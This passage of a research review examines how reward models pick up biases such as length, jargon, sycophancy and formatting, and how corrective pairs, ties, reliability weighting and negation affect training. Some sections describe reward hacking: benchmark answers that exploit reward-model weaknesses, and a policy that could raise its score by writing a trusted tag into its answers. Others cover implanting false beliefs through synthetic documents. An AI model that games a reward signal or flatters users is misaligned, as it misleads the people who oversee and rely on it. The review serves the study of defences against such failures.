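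Correcting several biases together worked about as well as correcting them separately. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for the longer version fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for people. Their preference for jargon fell from 47.5 to just over 23 percent, close to the human rate of 20.9 percent. RewardBench scores dropped by about 0.9 percent on average.

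The gains may be smaller in practice. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test pairs, from largely the same rewriting instructions, so the models may have learned to penalize the kind of jargon GPT-4o writes more than jargon in general. The largest gain was on vagueness, where three of the researchers made the human judgements because the questions needed expertise. Training also cut inputs off at 512 tokens, so the models may not have seen some of the padding in the long answers.

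The study also lacks a comparison with the same amount of ordinary preference data. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, supply one. They trained a language model to explain a reward model's choices and used its explanations to find suspicious patterns, such as padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details back. They built corrective pairs much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, with an added check that the chosen answer was still better after the rewrite. Their main test was RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that match a sound answer with one that exploits a weakness of reward models. These are the scores in percent, overall and for the sycophancy part:

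| Reward model | Overall: before | Overall: ordinary pairs | Overall: corrective pairs | Sycophancy: before | Sycophancy: ordinary pairs | Sycophancy: corrective pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

Ordinary pairs alone produced 60 to 71 percent of the overall gain, so much of the apparent debiasing may just come from more training. The evidence for corrective pairs is stronger on sycophancy, where ordinary pairs made all three models worse, as one would expect if annotators favour agreement. Corrective pairs did better than ordinary ones in every case, although the Skywork model still finished below its starting point. That model started with the best scores and gained least overall. *HARVE* (2026),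 which introduced the benchmark, reports better results from editing the reward head directly than from fine-tuning.

### Which pairs push hardest

The Bradley-Terry gradient shows why corrective pairs differ so much in strength. Suppose the rejected answer has the unwanted feature and the model gives that feature a score bonus b of 1. The chosen answer is better, and its quality adds 2 to the margin, the chosen score minus the rejected score. The margin is then 2 − 1 = 1. The push against the bonus, per unit of the feature, equals the error on the pair:

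push = 1 − sigmoid(margin) = 1 − sigmoid(1) = 0.27

If the answers are equally good, quality adds nothing to the margin, which is −1, and the push is 0.73. In the first pair, the quality gap lets the model pick the right answer despite its bias, which leaves little error to correct. Part of the update also goes to the weight on quality. If that weight is 1 and the quality gap is 2 units, the same step raises the weight by 0.54, twice as much as it lowers the bonus. The model can fit such pairs largely by relying more on quality while keeping its bias.

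This is a reason to train on pairs whose answers are close in quality, and on pairs that the model currently gets wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) takes the second idea furthest by searching for answers that fool the reward model and adding them to the training data. This made the models harder to exploit.

But close pairs carry a risk of their own. If two answers really are equally good, marking the plain one as better teaches the model that the feature is a fault. The alternative is to label the pair a tie. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) analyse a tie loss that averages the losses for the two possible winners:

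tie loss = −½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

Here m is the difference between the two scores, and the push towards equal scores is ½ tanh(m/2). The table compares the three kinds of pair at different bonus sizes. A positive number means the bonus falls, and a negative one means it rises.

| Bonus b for the feature | Chosen answer better by 2 | Equal quality, plain answer chosen | Equal quality, labelled a tie |
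|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | −0.23 |

Only the tie stops having an effect once the bias reaches zero. The equal-quality pair with a winner still pushes at half strength at that point, so it creates the opposite bias. The pair with a quality gap also overshoots, but slowly.

Since a tie has no effect when the model already scores its two answers equally, a developer can use fewer ties by choosing those with the largest score differences. Moya and colleagues found that this selection reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random sample of ties. They also show that an individual tie can increase the model's overall reliance on these features when features are correlated, because each tie penalizes the particular mix of features that separates its two answers. The theory covers policies trained with DPO whose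 log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, and it holds only for small amounts of tie data. The tie loss has the same form for a reward model.

Very small edits can also produce weak training updates. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of a Bradley-Terry update depends on the distance between the representations of the two answers as well as on the error. If an edit barely changes the representation, the gradients from the two answers nearly cancel, and the network hardly changes even when it scores the wrong answer higher. Minimal edits isolate the feature well, but the resulting pairs may need extra weight in training.

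### Correcting biases that nobody has named

Corrective pairs require a developer to know the bias in advance. RRM, short for robust reward model, avoids this by borrowing answers from other prompts. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, combine each training example with two others drawn at random, which gives six answers. For the original prompt, these make 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins.
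- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Half of the borrowed answers had been winners for their own prompts. If winners tend to be long or to open with a cheerful phrase, these traits now appear among the losers too, and the ties pair answers that have a trait with answers that lack it. The method doesn't require anyone to list the traits, but it works only for features unrelated to the prompt, and it assumes that even a rejected answer is better than an off-topic one.

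Most off-topic answers are easy to reject, so they would contribute little gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. In the example above, the pair with a push of 0.27 would pass this filter, but not once the bonus reached zero. About a third of the tested pairs passed, and adding them to the original 700,000 produced a training set of 2.4 million.

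The resulting model, built on Gemma-2-9B, scored 84.15 percent on RewardBench, compared with 80.61 percent for the ordinary model. Accuracy on the hard chat questions rose by 14 points, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Policies trained with it wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416, and did better in a comparison that adjusts for length. Liu and colleagues also planted an artificial bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers. When they used best-of-N on answers that sometimes had this opening, the RRM selected answers with the opening less often than the ordinary model did.

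These results do not isolate the effect of the swapped answers, because the RRM model also trained on more than three times as many pairs. The ties seem to have contributed little. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.5 to 51.7 percent, while the score on another chat benchmark, MT-Bench, rose slightly.

Crome, a later method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), adds pairs that differ in quality. RRM shows a model which features to ignore, but its new pairs contain little about what makes one relevant answer better than another. Crome uses a language model to name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrite an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. It labels the better version as preferred, then attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them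 a tie. The tie helps because a rewrite seldom changes only one thing. If a more accurate version is also longer, the first pair might teach the model to reward length, and the tie counteracts that.

In the toy model, the quality pairs raise the weight on quality and the ties lower the bonus for everything else. The experiments fit this division of labour. Every version of Crome with ties was more robust than the version with quality pairs alone. On RewardBench, with Gemma-2-9B and the same underlying data, results depended on whether the model read both answers together or scored each one separately:

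| Training | Both answers read together | Each answer scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 85.5 |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety, but it scored below RRM on the hard chat questions in three of the six comparisons that Srivastava and colleagues ran. Some of the improvement depended on which language model wrote the rewrites. With the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best score dropped from 87.8 to 85.2, still above RRM. Crome was also more robust on reWordBench, which rewords answers without changing their meaning.

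A large network can tell whether an answer fits its question, so a reward model trained on ties between off-topic answers could learn to ignore length and formatting only when both answers are off-topic. It would then still reward length and formatting when both answers are relevant, which is the case that matters in practice. Neither study rules this out. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between relevant answers, rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better one. This version did best on reWordBench but not on RewardBench, and they note that the content never matches perfectly.

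### When corrective data are too narrow

Researchers working on text classifiers had tried edited examples years earlier, with mixed results. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studied sentence pairs that people had minimally edited to change the correct label. In one pair, the first sentence describes children eating a pizza. The second, "the two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the first, but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it a contradiction. A classifier trained on many such edits can learn to check only the verb, and then miss the contradiction when an edit changes "two children" to "three children".

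A linear model shows how this happens. Suppose two sets of features are both relevant to the label, but the editors change only the first. The second set stays the same when the label flips, so it looks as uninformative as a spurious feature in the edited data, and the classifier learns to ignore it. Joshi and He prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the edited data do more harm than good unless the edited features carry at least about 77 percent of the useful signal (measured by squared size).

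Experiments with RoBERTa, a real language model, showed the same thing. After training on edits that only inserted words, it got 79.3 percent of new insertions right but 55.0 percent of edits involving negation. When trained on the same number of ordinary examples, it got 69.3 percent of the negation edits right. A greater variety of edits helped even when the total number of examples stayed fixed. The edits also strengthened a bias that was already in the data. People often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding "not", so negation became an even better predictor of the label. On test sentences where that shortcut fails, accuracy was 8 points lower than after training on ordinary data.

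*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found that counterfactual examples had no advantage over an equal amount of ordinary data. This may be partly because the edits were minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser and more varied changes to film reviews. On most unfamiliar test sets, classifiers trained on these reviews did better than classifiers trained on people's minimal edits.

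Bharadwaj and colleagues, who include Joshi, argue in their study of reward models that low diversity matters less when the edits target a specific bias. This is partly right, because their edits add an unwanted feature and leave the preferred answer unchanged, so they don't teach the model that a real sign of quality is irrelevant. But the researchers used only one rewriting instruction per bias. For sycophancy, they told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language. A model could learn to penalise phrases that do this and still be just as likely to reward an answer that quietly adopts the user's mistake.

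Training against specific biases can also leave related ones unchanged or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues compared the reward model FsfairX with OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. After the fine-tuning, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 percent, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84 percent.

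### Correcting too far

In work by Bharadwaj and colleagues, corrective pairs moved reward models away from human judgement on sycophancy and lists, because such pairs push in one direction wherever the model starts. Even before the correction, the reward models favoured the flattering version less often than people did. On lists, their preferences matched people's almost exactly, with both preferring the list in about nine pairs out of ten. Sycophancy had looked like an obvious target for correction because chatbots used as judges favoured the flattering version in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people.

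The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough idea of the right target. If people choose the version with a feature in a share s of otherwise matched pairs, the bonus that best fits their choices is log(s/(1 − s)). For the rewritten answers this comes to about −1.3 for jargon, −0.7 for length and +2.2 for lists. Lowering the bonus for jargon or length moves a model towards the target, and lowering it for lists moves it away. Ties would not solve the problem for lists either, since they pull the bonus towards zero. (Agreement with people is a questionable target for sycophancy, where the complaint is that people reward flattery too.)

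Length is the most familiar bias, and some recent reward models already penalise it. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which balancing the length of chosen and rejected answers reduced the correlation between reward and length. Balancing length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. RRM could have a similar effect, because the chosen answers in its augmented data were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones.

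A developer can catch some of these errors before training. Human judgements on 100 pairs per feature were enough for Bharadwaj and colleagues to show that their reward models did not favour lists or flattery more often than people did. Such a check takes few resources compared with training, but it only covers the features someone thought to test.

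## Does it matter how reliable the source of a correction is?

Ordinary training weights every label equally, whoever supplied it. A language model can come to learn more from sources that have proved reliable in its training data, but merely looking authoritative seems to give a text little extra influence. For reward models, developers can weight each comparison by its estimated reliability, which works well if the estimates are good but hardly at all if they are poor.

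### The Bayesian standard

Bayes' rule determines how far a report should change a belief. If a source is right with probability q, each independent report against a belief divides the odds on that belief by q/(1 − q):

odds after n contrary reports = prior odds / (q / (1 − q))^n

Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of a claim (odds of 99 to 1) and then hears ten independent reports that contradict it. If each source is right two times in three, each report halves the odds. Ten reports divide the odds by 1,024, and the belief falls to about 9 percent. If each source is right only 52.6 percent of the time, ten reports divide the odds by less than 3, and the belief stays at about 97 percent. Matching the ten better reports would take about 67 of these weaker ones. If the ten better reports all copy a single original, they count as one, and the belief falls only to 98 percent.

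A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns how often annotators choose the better answer. If they pick the better of two answers two times in three, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69, however many labels there are. A Bayesian who knew the annotators' accuracy would instead add up the evidence and, with enough labels, become almost certain which answer was better.

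### Trapped priors

A trapped prior is a belief that contrary evidence cannot dislodge, because the belief itself determines how much credit that evidence receives. The usual example is a phobia. Suppose a woman remembers 99 of the last 100 dogs she met as dangerous. She then meets a calm dog, and calm behaviour is five times as likely from a safe dog as from a dangerous one. Her odds that this dog is dangerous fall from 99:1 to about 20:1, so she is still 95 percent sure it is dangerous. If she now remembers it as another dangerous dog, her count rises to 100 out of 101, and she is slightly more afraid of dogs than before she met it.

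The objection is that a correct Bayesian would never fall into this trap. A strong prior can make a belief slow to change, but it cannot turn evidence against the belief into evidence for it. Someone updating correctly would count the calm dog as 0.95 of a dangerous one, which lowers the estimate from 99 to 98.96 percent, and seeing enough calm dogs would end the fear. The trap therefore requires a mistake in updating. The woman's mistake is to round a probable judgement up to a certain one and then treat it as a new observation.

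A Bayesian may still reasonably lose trust in a source that contradicts a firm belief. Suppose a source is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). After one report against a belief held at 99 percent, the probability that the source is good falls from 50 to 18 percent, and the belief falls to 97.7 percent. After ten such reports in total, each based on a separate observation, the belief has dropped to 22 percent and the probability that the source is good has risen to 78 percent.

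In standard reward-model training, a bias does not reduce how much the model learns from a correction, because the more strongly the model favours the wrong answer, the more a corrective pair changes it. A bias could reduce that learning if the training text shows where a statement came from, or if a model helps decide which labels to trust.

### Learning which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether a language model learns more from statements that carry a mark of reliability. The experiment had these steps:

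1. The researchers took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, such as where the person lived. They replaced most of the names with random strings, so Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They wrote short definitions linking strings to names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. In the first stage of training, one tag always marked true definitions and the other always marked false ones.
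3. In that first stage, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on the definitions and on questions with answers. The definitions and questions were separate examples, so the model could discover which tag was reliable only by connecting them.
4. In the second stage, they trained the same model on definitions of new strings, some with each tag. This stage had no questions.
5. They then asked the model questions about the new strings, counting the definitions with both tags as true.

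The model answered better when the new definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. The model had learned to predict both equally well as text but made more use of the ones with the reliable tag.

On ordinary questions, the gap was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It was much larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string. The paper shows the sizes of these gaps only in graphs. On one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did even better than those with the reliable tag, so part of the effect may be learned distrust of the unreliable tag.

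Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags in the first stage predicted whether a definition was true. The model ignored tags that were right half the time. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model made more use of false definitions with the reliable tag than of true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions. This resembles a trapped prior, because a source's good record outweighed direct evidence that it was wrong in a particular case.

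The effect largely disappeared when the name came before the string in the definition, and it weakened when each training step used more examples. It appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, but on a harder dataset about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo showed it. The researchers also found it in an image network that was given grids of handwritten digits, with a row of black and white squares as the tag. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to the classifiers in earlier sections.

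### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model learned what the tags mean, with one standing for "is" and the other for "isn't". *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), a summary of the work by its first author, points out that knowing a tag's meaning would help a model interpret a sentence in its prompt but does not explain why the tag should change how the model updates its weights.

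A second explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model might store all the definitions but learn to recall only those with the reliable tag. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations which tag had introduced a string. With the standard word order, the probe failed even though the tag still affected the answers, so the model probably does not look up the tag when it answers.

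The third explanation concerns gradients. A small training step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by approximately

change in question loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (definition gradient · question gradient)

If the gradients for a definition and its matching question point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer, but if they are perpendicular, the model can memorise the definition without any effect on the answer. After the first stage, but before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those for the matching questions. This explains how the model can learn more from one sentence than from another with equal loss, but not what produces the alignment. Gradient descent in small batches tends to favour aligned gradients, which would fit the weaker effect in large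 batches, but large batches also made the model worse overall.

### Credibility that is only displayed

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the apparent authority of a source made little difference. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then had another language model, Claude, revise the documents in four ways and compared the results:

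| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known people and institutions | No difference |
| Believable but fictional people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No difference |
| Everyday words in place of technical language | Somewhat lower on some tests |

The last result is hard to interpret because the rewriting also made the documents more generic. The drop was clearest on a test that used highly technical text, so a mismatch in style may partly explain it.

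The content of the documents mattered much more. When Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set of documents, removing inconsistencies or stating the claim more directly substantially increased the model's belief in it. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with the least plausible claims. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was also a good predictor of success, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. Claims with lower prior odds needed more evidence, roughly as Bayes' rule would suggest.

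The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model thousands of questions whose answers agreed with one tag and contradicted the other, which was evidence of each tag's reliability. In the cake study, nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that claims from famous baking schools were more accurate than claims from invented ones. Every document also supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources.

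Pretraining could have taught Llama that well-known institutions are usually right, and the result is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. But Slocum and colleagues made the comparison with their full set of documents, which was enough to implant most claims, so a modest advantage for credible sources might show up only with a few hundred documents. Both studies tested language models that answer questions, so applying either result to a reward model is an inference.

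### Reliability stated in a prompt

Language models respond to a source's credibility when the prompt states it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models a false claim and told them how often its source had been right before. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models adopted the claim.

Models vary widely in how much they respond to a source's stated accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed a source's wrong answers 1.3 percent of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20 percent, and 58.6 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. For Claude, the rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 percent, while Qwen3-32B followed sources of high and low stated accuracy about equally often.

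Some responses are clearly wrong by the Bayesian standard. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models that a predictor was right 0 percent of the time, then gave them the predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question. Both models moved towards that answer, even though a predictor that is always wrong must be wrong about this question too. They also moved further towards the answer when the predictor was described as 1 percent accurate than when it was described as 5 percent accurate.

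These experiments do not change the models' weights. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), another prompt study, states that it measured how sensitive models are to the way a source is described, not calibrated learning about its reliability. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses a benchmark that separates misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement. The models' response to the always-wrong predictor seems to be a failure to act, since the prompt had already stated the predictor's accuracy.

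### A trusted tag can become a new bias

A tag works only if the model has learned to trust it, so a developer might train a model to trust corrections marked "expert-checked". The danger is that the model may then follow the tag even when the correction is wrong. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three language models on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time. The effect was just as strong when they replaced "Reward" with a nonsense word.

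Models followed the note more often when it had been more reliable in training. On a set of science questions, a model trained with the note on the right option half the time followed a misplaced note in 5.3 percent of cases, while a model trained with the note always on the right option did so in 94.6 percent. Without the note, their accuracies were 91 and 86 percent respectively, so a test that left the note out would have missed nearly all of this dependence. Telling the models to ignore the note barely helped, and two of them still followed it in 97 and 100 percent of cases.

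Jia and Wu also trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization, which is closer to reward-model training because it learns an implicit reward model. With the misplaced note, the model scored the wrong option highest in 81 percent of questions when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak (β = 0.05) and in 62 percent when it was stronger (β = 0.1). They did not test a separate reward model. If one learned to rely on a visible tag in the same way, a policy could raise its score by writing the tag into its answers.

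### Weighting comparisons by reliability

Developers can avoid that risk by keeping reliability out of the text and putting it in the loss. The usual method adds a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

This β measures how consistently an annotator's choices follow the true rewards, and is unrelated to the β in policy training. When β is 1, the formula is the ordinary one. When β is near 0, the choice is almost random, so the comparison has little effect on the scores. Using one β for all comparisons only rescales the scores. Earlier methods let β vary with the annotator's expertise, the kind of feedback or the difficulty of the comparison. Others estimate β and the rewards together from the annotators' choices.

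Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first number mentioned. The weight is then

β = sigmoid(k · (θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around that point. The estimate is about the chosen answer rather than the question, so an annotator who avoids the bias on a tricky question keeps a high weight.

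This can let a minority of correct labels outweigh a biased majority. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the biased answer scores 1.10 higher than the correct one. Now suppose k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the judge gives D = 0.8 for the biased choices and 0.2 for the correct one. The weight β is then 0.05 for each biased label and 0.95 for the correct label, and the loss is lowest when the correct answer scores about 2.6 higher. The preference reverses once the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label.

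Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four, trained reward models on these labels, and used the reward models to train policies. Their results, as the percentage of correct answers from the policy, were:

| Biased labels for each correct one | Fixed β of 1 | β set by the judge |
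|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

Before this training, the language model got 42.4 percent right. Other fixed values of β and random values also failed, so the improvement came from knowing which labels to doubt. The main weakness of the evidence is that it comes from a simulation in which every pair contained one clearly biased answer and one correct one. In ordinary preference data, many answers are partly right and annotators disagree for good reasons.

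### When the biased model is the judge

Weighting methods need an estimate of reliability from somewhere, and a biased model may supply a biased estimate. Suppose a reward model favours flattering answers, giving them a 75 percent chance of winning against equally good plain ones. A developer retrains it on pairs of this kind, and trusts each label according to how likely the current model finds it. The table shows the flattering answer's chance of winning after training has reached the lowest loss, for three different sets of labels:

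| Labels favouring the plain answer | Equal weights | Weighted by the model's own probability, 1 round | Same, 3 rounds | Labels below 50 percent discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 67% | 47% | 100% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 100% |

Balanced data remove the bias at once when all labels have equal weight, but leave it unchanged when the model weights the labels. Contrary data also reduce the bias more slowly at first when the model sets the weights. After three rounds, the model with 75 percent contrary labels has overshot because it has counted the same labels three times as if they were new. The last column shows a true trapped prior, where the model rejects every label that contradicts its bias, so no amount of contrary data can reduce the bias.

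Agreement between annotators is an equally risky guide. If most of them like flattery, the few who resist it will look unreliable.

The debiasing methods for classifiers do the reverse. Automatic feature reweighting, described earlier, gives more weight to examples whose labels the first network considers improbable, on the theory that they contradict its bias. Reliability weighting would treat many of the same examples as mistakes. A label's low probability under the model is not enough to tell whether it is a correction or an error.

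Evidence from language models suggests that judges favour answers they already support. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a proposed answer is more persuasive to a model that already supports it, and that the errors a model typically makes are especially likely to spread when an outside source repeats them. These results are about evidence given in a prompt, but a language model judging preference pairs also works from a prompt, so the same weakness could affect the weights it assigns.

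In the experiment by Horter and colleagues, the judge and the reward model used on the large dataset were both versions of Mistral 7B, yet the judge identified the more biased answer in 82 percent of pairs. This is somewhat encouraging, because a model can apparently recognise some biases in another model's choices more reliably than it avoids them in its own answers. But the results varied by type of bias. For the 21 types that the judge detected more than 85 percent of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. For the four types where it was right less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point.

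For some biases, the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify those biases and reverse the judge's verdicts on them. Without this correction, the method would have given the most weight to the comparisons it was meant to discount.

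## What does a model learn when it is told that something is not so?

Instead of collecting corrective examples, a developer might simply state that a bias is wrong. What a model learns from a denial depends on where the negation occurs:

- It can be in an input that the model has to judge, such as a review that calls a film "not good".
- It can be in a training sentence that denies a claim, such as "it is false that lists make an answer better".
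- It can be in the label, as when a preference pair marks an answer as rejected or a training example belongs to the category "false".

Language models still often mishandle a "not" in an input, and training on a denial can strengthen the claim it denies. Labels work more reliably because they enter the loss directly, so the model doesn't have to interpret them.

### Negation in an input

Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a score for each word, with +2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −1 for "not", and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Not good" scores +1, so it is labeled positive. Changing the score for "not" to −3 would fix this, but it would also lower "not bad" from −3 to −5, when it should be positive. No single score for "not" works for both phrases, because it would have to be below −2 to make "not good" negative and above +2 to make "not bad" positive.

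The classifier needs an interaction, a term that counts only when two words occur together. With "not" back at −1, an extra −3 for "not" with "good" brings "not good" to −2, and an extra +4 for "not" with "bad" brings "not bad" to +1. Training changes such a term only if the two words occur together in the data, by the span argument from the second section. A neural network can share one interaction across many words, so it may not need an example of "not" with every adjective.

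Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language classifiers with large numbers of simple sentences. They tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had scored 92.7 and 94.8 percent on a standard test. These are the failure rates in percent:

| Test sentence | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
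|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "That is a private aircraft" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private" | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated positive with other words in between | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

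The commercial classifiers almost always failed when the negation was far from the word it reversed. They rarely misjudged plain neutral sentences but often misjudged negated neutral ones. A fixed score of −1 for "not" would cause these errors by lowering a neutral total from 0 to −1, but the published figures do not show which wrong answer the classifiers gave. BERT and RoBERTa did badly on neutral sentences with or without negation, so those results show little about how they handle "not".

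### Negation words as a spurious feature

Some classifiers have the opposite fault and react to a negation word regardless of the rest of the input. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build the standard datasets, developers showed crowd workers the first sentence and asked them to write the second. Adding a negation is an easy way to write a contradiction.

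In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs that a pair of sentences was labeled a contradiction. They trained a simple classifier that was given only the second sentence of each pair, which should have made the task impossible. It was right 67 percent of the time on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common label. Other clues besides negation included vague words and sentence length.

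The imbalance can be extreme. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every training example containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes MultiNLI data in which only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (0.7 percent) combine a negation word with the label "entailment".

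Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" creates a new spurious feature, because the word then appears mostly in the other two categories. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

A classifier can ignore "not" or overreact to it for the same reason. It gives the word a roughly fixed effect, even though the right effect depends on the rest of the input.

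### Newer language models

Language models have improved a lot since those tests, but they still make both mistakes. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, added one "not" to each of 1,950 texts so that true statements became false and false ones became true. They asked language models whether each text contained a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported claim. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5 to 55.3 percent on answers to questions and from 78 to 45 percent on dialogue, where guessing would score 50. The models also tended to call negated text hallucinated, much as the inference classifiers tended to label it "contradiction".

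These were small models, but newer and larger ones have the same problem. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When Claude Sonnet 5 had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one about 40 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52 percent of the time. These figures may somewhat overstate the problem, because few people ask such questions and a model might take the "not" for a mistake.

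Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, call this failure negation blindness, because the model has learned the fact but doesn't account for the negation. Larger models now seem less prone to it, as Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters repeated their answers 61, 53 and 37 percent of the time, respectively. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found the reverse in an older model family, where the smallest model did best on negated facts.

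Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If the same holds for biases, denying a bias in the prompt would have the least effect on the strongest ones.

Language models usually respond to negation, but too weakly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave four open models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong next word. The models scored the right word higher on 92 to 97 percent of prompts without negation, but on 45 to 58 percent of those with it. Adding the negation still shifted the scores toward the right word in 95 to 98 percent of pairs. For example, if "bird" leads the other word by 4 points after "can fly" and the negation reduces that lead by 3, "bird" still scores higher.

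Zhou and colleagues traced much of the error to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur with "fly" whether or not the sentence negates it. Disabling that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64 and 69 percent. The two studies disagree about how models get negation right, though on both accounts a strong association can outweigh the negation. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a favourite alternative of the same type.

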